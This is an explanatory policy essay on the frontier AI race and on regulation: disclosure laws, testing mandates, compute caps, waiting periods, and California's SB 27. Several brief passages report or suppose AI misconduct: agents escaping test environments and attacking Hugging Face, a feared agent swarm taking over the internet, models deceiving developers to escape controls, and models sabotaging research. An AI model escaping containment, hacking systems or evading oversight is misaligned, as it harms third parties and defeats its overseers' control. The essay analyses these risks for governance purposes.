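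This is real progress, and competition to build better models helped make it possible. However, the same agents can speed up capability research, so the result does not show that safety is catching up. The problem also had a measurable score, which suits AI agents better than the parts of safety research where nobody yet knows what success would look like.

### Testing the "race to the top"

Anthropic was founded on the idea that a safety-conscious company has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful companies will set the standard. Dubach explains in *Two Anthropics* that a leading position lets Anthropic publish its practices and hire the best alignment researchers. Rivals are then supposed to copy those practices, in the "race to the top" that Amodei describes.

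The claim is hard to test because companies may adopt similar practices for other reasons. In a convincing case, the first company would give up something for the practice, such as revenue, chips or time, and rivals would soon adopt it without a law requiring them to. There would also be some evidence that they were responding to the first company. The practice would have to survive tougher competition, and outsiders would have to be able to confirm that it changed decisions, for example by delaying a dangerous model. The benefit would also have to outweigh the harm from anything the first company had done to speed up the race.

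Published safety frameworks, in which companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities, are the usual example. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to Longterm Wiki. The order and speed of adoption support Anthropic's claim. But Dubach points out that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies independently, and that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor.

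The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law caused at least some of the recent improvement. The frameworks still sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have also weakened or dropped the most demanding element, a commitment to pause that would have slowed them down.

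Outside evaluators are a better example, because OpenAI admitted them soon after Anthropic did and no law required either company to. OpenAI went first in another recent case, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss on November 22. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Pachocki suggested that companies could use such figures to set common limits on capability. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as "responding in kind". This is the clearest case of one company answering another's disclosure with its own. But no one has yet shown that evaluators or loss curves delay a model.

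Critics reply that Anthropic has done more to speed up AI than to make it safer. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes this case about the founders' earlier work, though its author says it is not a balanced account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is milder, concluding that the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

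The share of compute devoted to safety would be a better test than any of these examples. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind published this figure, measured the same way as Anthropic's 6% and checked by outsiders, researchers and customers could compare the companies. The race to the top would pass the test if the companies then competed to raise their shares and kept them high, and fail if each found reasons not to publish or if the shares rose only because companies had relabelled their research.

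### Why it is hard to isolate competition

The safety index covers nine companies, and only three of them have an overall grade above D+. With so few companies to compare, differences in leadership, wealth or national law can easily look like effects of competition.

The companies also choose most of what outsiders see. Anthropic allowed METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up its research, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason for disclosing less, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", though keeping such information secret might also slow the race. Voluntary disclosure also makes comparisons unfair, since Anthropic can be criticised for its 6% only because it published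 the figure.

Competition's effect on safety work is hard to measure, mainly because there is no comparable group of frontier developers that isn't racing. Researchers can compare a company with its own past, but since 2023 the models have become far more capable, new laws have arrived, and AI has started to do much of the research. Each of these changes could affect safety effort even if competition had stayed the same. A rule that slowed all the companies equally would come closer to a fair test, especially if they had already been publishing the share of their effort that goes to safety for some time.

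## The case for regulating during the race, and the laws passed so far

AI companies have done little to slow themselves down, so both sides look to governments. Supporters of the precondition argument expect governments to fail too unless the race stops first. Their opponents want to regulate now and think any later halt would depend on the rules and institutions built in the meantime.

### Why some people would regulate first

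A halt has little support among governments. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence was before the Senate and had no timetable for a vote, but neither did the two milder safety bills described in the same article. Voters may be more willing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, though a slowdown is a much weaker measure than a halt.

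A halt is also hard to enforce abroad. Amodei has argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. A national testing rule doesn't need those states' consent, and it can bind foreign companies that sell in the country. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring all companies to accept them.

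Legislators can pass rules in steps, starting with those most of them already accept. Each step also gives officials staff, tests and data they would need to enforce a halt. For example, officials couldn't enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement without knowing how much AI research AI systems were doing. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to track this.

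However, a law does not by itself create the institutions needed to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This is a problem for regulation, but a halt passed tomorrow would rely on the same understaffed agency.

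### Amodei's proposal for AI testing, modelled on aviation

In June 2026 Amodei explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that if a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of its compliance effort. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's policy. Disclosure laws were supposed to produce the evidence for stricter and better aimed laws later.

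By June Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, above all with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He now wanted AI to be regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airliners. The agency has to certify a design before it can carry passengers, and can ground it afterwards. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would confine this power to the four dangers, to make it harder for officials to reward friends and punish enemies.

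Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By December, three bills in Congress included a power to block dangerous models.

Aviation shows that a government can restrain its country's leading manufacturer during a commercial race. In March 2019 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing lost orders to its European rival, Airbus. But the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification, and it grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had done so. The analogy is also imperfect because an AI model, unlike an aircraft in a hangar, can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of a model that the company did not intend to release,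 so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack.

In his November essay calling a halt infeasible and undesirable, Amodei also cited AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Lifland objects that Amodei says little about international coordination, as if the United States could make the risk very small by slowing down alone. That is a fair criticism of the case for regulating first, which is much stronger on domestic rules than on what to do about China.

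### The academic case against deregulating to win

Amodei's company would have to obey these rules, but it might also profit from them if smaller rivals could not afford the tests. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who does not run an AI company, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead makes the country safer.

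Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he sees little point in giving up permanent safety for a temporary lead. On innovation, he cites research on environmental rules, including a review which found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. On security, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, which would threaten the country that deregulated along with everyone else.

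The point about short leads can also support the opposite conclusion, since a short delay could then erase a company's whole lead. Abiri can answer that a lead so easily lost isn't worth much, but that is less persuasive if recursive self-improvement allows a small lead to grow. The environmental evidence is weaker still, because cars, unlike AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement, don't help design their successors.

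### Signs that the race blocks strict rules

Abiri's paper also contains some of the best evidence for the premise that governments in a race refuse strict rules. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

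In early November 2026, President Trump said he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

These quotations show that opponents of regulation cite the race, but not that the race is why they oppose regulation. Abiri thinks the story survives because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. If he is right, a halt would do little to help legislators, because the companies would still dislike strict rules and would find another reason to give for opposing them.

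The first big test came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

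The veto is only limited evidence that frontier AI development must stop before it can be regulated. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's design, not to its effect on a race with China, although opponents had warned that it would drive AI companies out of California. Most of the leading American developers are based in the state, and its legislature still passed a strict bill while they were racing. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

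The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. A Senate committee then made compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The full Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

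Attempts to override state AI laws continued in 2026. A draft federal bill published in June could have overridden the laws on frontier developers in three states, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such an override can remove protections that the federal law doesn't replace. For example, the state laws count a model deceiving its developers to escape their controls as a safety incident, but the draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it worse than nothing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, while giving the federal government the power to block models.

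By early December Congress had not enacted any of these overrides, and opinion had moved against them. Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for the same thing in a letter published by ARI (2026). So the race has helped delay strict rules in the United States, but fear of losing it has not been enough to make Congress forbid them.

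Europe has hesitated as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act by up to 16 months, out of concern for European competitiveness. But the delay mainly affected rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### What has become law

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier developers: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Amodei counts all three as transparency laws. California's law, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its voluntary promises some legal force, though it can still rewrite them. New York's legislature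 first passed a stronger bill that banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had the ban removed from the final law.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

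The Commission may soon use its powers under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If so, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but not what they do in their laboratories beforehand.

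China is a better test than Europe of whether governments will restrain their own companies, because most of the frontier developers that European law binds are American or Chinese. Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, so regulators can delay or refuse a release. China has applied these rules to its own companies while they were trying to catch up with American ones, and the gap has still narrowed.

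The Chinese assessments are mostly about what a system might say, especially about politics, and much less about hacking or loss of control. They also exempt research and systems that the public can't use. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners using them through websites or apps. So China has shown that a government in a race will make its companies wait for approval, but not that it will do so to prevent an AI catastrophe.

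The table sorts the main measures by the strongest things they allow a government to do. A measure can appear more than once.

| Power | Enacted | Not enacted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | State laws in California, New York and Illinois; EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act |
| Require testing | EU AI Act; Chinese rules, mainly on content | SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act; MONITOR Act; SAFE AI Act |
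| Block a release | EU AI Act, within the EU; Chinese rules on public services; general US export controls | SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act; MONITOR Act; SAFE AI Act |
| Limit development | None of these laws | SAFE AI Act; Sanders's ban on superintelligence |

### Blocking models without a new law

The American export controls in the table rest on older powers that Congress did not design for AI safety. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

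Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and gave officials the partners' names. The administration approved a general release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two cases and a "voluntary framework" that the White House kept secret amount to an unofficial licensing system.

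A binding order held back two frontier models, which refutes the claim that meaningful regulation is impossible during a race. It also shows that a government can act much faster by order than by legislation. However, export controls usually keep technology away from foreign rivals, so an administration that wanted only to win the race might have used them in the same way. The order also did not stop Anthropic from developing more models, and the company released Claude Opus 5 the following month.

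The episode is not a good model for regulation either. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to hold back one company's model while approving a favoured competitor's. That worry is plausible because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. A statute could keep the power to block models but add published standards and a right of appeal.

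### Three federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three serious bills before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the draft became a bill in only seven weeks. The bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and put the biggest spenders in higher tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

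Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the bill may have lost its leading Republican because of the revision.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a full licensing system, in which companies need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect make the administration's existing practice official. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing.

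The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 that included civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

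Having the government do the testing makes sense while there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But hiring the evaluators would take time, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which is how long the entire takeoff lasts at full speed in Gan's model of the race. The emergency power would be available almost immediately, so for the first 18 months the government could stop a model but would have few of the tests it needs to decide when to do so.

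None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

The race may not be to blame for this record, because Congress is slow to regulate technology even when there is no race. It has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and Schiff thinks it failed on social media too. Arguments about overriding state laws, which a halt to AI development would not settle, also hold up bills that have nothing to do with China. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the same disagreement over two bills to protect children online.

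### Are the enacted laws too weak to count?

Supporters of the precondition argument can reply that governments have enacted only rules that hardly affect the race. American states require disclosure. Europe's rules are strict, but Europe has the least to lose from them, and China's are strict mainly about speech. When legislatures in California and New York passed stricter rules, governors vetoed them or had them removed.

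This reply is largely right, and it suggests a narrower version of the premise. Governments in a race will inspect AI products and sometimes block them, but they have so far been unwilling to limit development itself. That unwillingness matters more as AI systems take over AI research, because a company may then do its most dangerous work before it has anything to release. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate in September also consider transparency insufficient and asked for government safety standards, but they wanted Congress to pass them while development continued.

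People who would regulate first can answer that weak laws have often become strong ones after an accident. American drug law is probably the best example. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly required honest labels, and a company did not have to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

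The weak law helped because it had created an agency with inspectors who could track down the bottles, and because its obvious failure showed legislators what was missing. Congress also had a stronger bill ready to pass, which had been stuck there since 1933. Congress in 2026 is in a somewhat similar position, with three strong bills drafted and state disclosure laws already in force.

But drug law took 32 years to get from labels to safety tests, and focusing on well-known examples like this one overlooks the weak laws that stayed weak. Strengthening laws this way also depends on an accident bad enough to move legislators but small enough to recover from. The incidents of 2026 have been small enough, and they led to stronger bills within months, but not yet to a federal law. A worse accident might lead to one, but the law would come too late if the accident involved permanently losing control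 of an AI system.

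## Rules that limit the speed of development without stopping it

No government has yet limited how fast a company may develop new models, but several proposals made since August 2026 would do so without halting development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but says nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version unless someone works out a good one first.

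### Four options for slowing American companies

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for the US government. It proposes starting with the simplest and moving on to options that could work better but are harder to run.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away.

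The government could then set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. It could instead restrict which models do AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A third option, which Lifland and colleagues consider ideal but hard to carry out, is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe.

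This sequence begins with a pause because a pause is easy to set up, not because the race rules out the other options. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. They now think it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although in their earlier scenario, AI 2040, countries coordinated before the United States seriously regulated its own companies. Slowing American companies would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal.

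### What minimum shares leave for research

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and must use 70 to serve customers and 25 for published safety research. That leaves 5 for making its models more capable. The racing companies in Gan's model use 50 for that, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64.

In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute, so cutting research compute from 50 units to 5 still leaves 32% of the speed. The table uses his formula to calculate the length of the takeoff under several compute limits.

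| Rule | Capability research, units out of 100 | Speed of research compared with racing | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 100% | 18 months |
| Research cap of 15% | 15 | 55% | 25 months |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5 | 32% | 33 months |
| Everything for customers | 0 | 0% | never ends |

The limits also loosen by themselves, because they are shares of a growing total. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of it will equal half of today's total in about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, which would help. The government could use an index that combines many tests, and keep some tests private so that companies can't train for them.

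Larsen and Dean propose a direct cap on capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, by about a year. Gan's formula roughly agrees, giving a delay of about seven months, or nine for a company that starts from 64%. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

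A minimum share of compute for safety research works much better alongside a minimum share for customers. In Gan's model, when only safety research has a minimum, companies take compute away from customers to race harder. The 70% minimum for customers would stop them from doing this.

Companies could still try to pass off capability research as safety research. The August proposal includes a clever deterrent that doesn't require auditors to tell the two apart. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions, so a company that cheated would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. But any capability discovery published this way would speed up every company, including those abroad. Serving customers can also contribute to research if a company trains its next model on the answers it sells. Larsen and Dean count the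 compute used to produce those answers as capability work.

Even an honest company might be unable to meet the exact figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle because chips are spare, out of service or newly installed. If idle chips counted towards the total, the company could not reach 95% even by doing no capability research.

Gan considers taking the extra safety compute from customers instead of research. In his model, doing this early in the takeoff cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. For the same loss of service, rules that also cut research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point, provided they delay no capability by more than a year. This result assumes that research takes 50% of compute. If research takes more than about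 64%, which is its share at Larsen and Dean's example company, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

### A waiting period for new models

Under a waiting period, a company may finish a new model and sell it, but its researchers must keep using older models for a fixed time. Auditors would use the company's records to check which model ran each research job and when that model finished training. If a company finished a new model every 61 days, the interval between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a nine-month wait would keep its researchers about four models behind. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would keep them about one model behind.

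A waiting period has little effect while people do most of the research, but its effect grows as AI takes over. In Gan's scenario, a model at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as one at the start with the same compute, and a wait postpones each step of that gain. A cap on research compute works immediately. For these reasons, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, though they rate the cap alone as equal to or slightly better than the wait alone. Lifland and colleagues add that waiting also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

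Researchers could evade the wait by using another company's new model, or by buying the results of research that an outside firm did with its own new model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has instead proposed that a model must be public before its maker can use it for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the reasoning but fears perverse incentives, most obviously that a company in a hurry to use a model would release it before testing it properly.

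### A ceiling on risk

A risk ceiling limits danger directly and lets the company decide how to stay below it. The company would set out its evidence in a safety case, and independent assessors would check it and estimate the risk. If the estimate were above the ceiling, the company would have to slow down or change its methods. For example, it could switch to an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, and get credit for the lower risk, which it would not get under a cap on compute.

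A risk ceiling of 1% a month allows a total risk of about 17% over an 18-month takeoff, or about 42% if three companies are each allowed their own 1%. A longer takeoff allows more, about 28% for one company over 33 months, unless assessors lower the ceiling over time.

Nobody can measure a 1% chance of something that has never happened, so the estimate would depend heavily on judgement. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a risk ceiling more vulnerable than the other options to malicious or incompetent officials.

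The think tank IFP proposes a condition that might be easier to judge. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have an incentive to move resources from the research to serving customers or to making the research safer. This puts little burden on companies until the danger is near, but it works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed the level.

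### Who checks, and what they could miss

A company could evade almost any of these limits by using chips hidden from auditors. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this applies even to a waiting period, since the company could run a forbidden model on those chips. Lifland would therefore start with regular, audited reports of how each company uses its compute.

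The full version of the proposal for a research cap, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explains how such reports would work:

1. The company logs every job that its chips run, including who started it, what data it used and how long it took.
2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and convert time on different chips into a common unit.
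3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The method needs no major technical advance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and serving customers among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

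Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will do research on someone else's chips or label capability work as something else. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest defence against relabelling would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then the company could not use the compute it saved to improve safety. Their own definition of capability work therefore excludes some safety work, and they are not very concerned about how it classifies jobs that need very little compute.

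Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a cap of 15% might use 21% and, on Gan's assumptions, do research 18% faster than the rule intends. Tighter limits need more accurate audits, because with the same error a company allowed only 5% might use 11% and do research 48% faster than intended.

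A limit that covered only large training runs would be easier to check. But Lifland warns that unused improvements in algorithms would pile up, and capabilities could jump when the government next approved a training run. China could also steal the improvements before American companies had used them.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan that relies more on inspection than on compute limits. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify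 compliance. The steps do not have to come strictly in order.

In November Amodei turned part of this plan into an outline for legislation, with five principles:

1. risk assessments
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the fourth kind of speed limit. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, agrees with him about liability.

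The main criticism is that the plan would slow AI too little. Lifland expects the proposed wait to cause a delay of about two months, while Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. To reach that target, either the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably or the fifth principle would have to provide most of the delay.

The plan may also come too late. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Congress would have to move unusually fast to pass a law in that time. Still, a modest wait is easier to enact than a severe one, and the agency could tighten it later.

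### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. Its sponsors include California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Secure AI Project. The most detailed criticism is in *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who want the bill to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project.

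Both mechanisms would start on April 1, 2027. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The cap would limit the share of compute that these developers use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

The waiting period would begin with the developer's last change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During this period, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell it or use it for safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to significantly improve how it trains models.

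Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI development in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety.

The bill leaves blank both the percentage of the cap and the length of the wait. Whether it has much effect depends on these numbers. A cap of 15% would force Larsen and Dean's example company to cut its research compute by about three quarters, while a cap of 65% would not affect the company.

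The April start date is ambitious. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves less than three months. California laws normally take effect the following January, and an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even April may be too late, according to Lifland and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and Lifland and colleagues' medians are later in 2027.

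Lifland and colleagues are most concerned that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company could do its research with a small new model instead of the old, large ones allowed under the waiting period. They think small models have probably improved fast enough for this to work already.

Carlsmith cites a rate at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would work only against models slightly above the threshold, because nine months of progress would make a new model as good as an old one trained with about 2.2 times the compute. For a new model to match an old one trained with ten times as much, the compute needed would have to halve every 2.7 months. Progress may already be that fast now that AI does so much of the research, but either way the exemption will matter more each year. Lifland and colleagues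 recommend removing or revising it.

Enforcement would be weak at first. Companies would not need independent verification of their reports until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit them itself before then. The bill measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so a company could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Startups could also do research with a frontier company's newest model without waiting. That research would not count toward the company's cap, but the results might still reach the company.

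The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply. For each violation, the attorney general could also seek a fine of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. A fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, would not be much of a deterrent for companies that spend over a billion dollars on research.

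Most of these faults are easy to correct in a newly introduced bill. It also has surprisingly broad support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports favourable reactions from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the commentator roon doubts that caps should be set as a share of compute. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

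A federal law could still override SB 27. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, though the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

### A federal limit on capability growth

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit applies to the results of research instead of the compute used, so a company could not get round it by relabelling research or switching to smaller models.

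The government would need a reliable measure of capability, however, and the best models already reach the maximum score on many tests. Mowshowitz finds pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to publish, promising as one of several measures. A company also learns how capable a model is only after training it, when the model may already exceed the limit. The rule would have to cover this case, for example by barring the company from using the model until the limit rises to the model's level.

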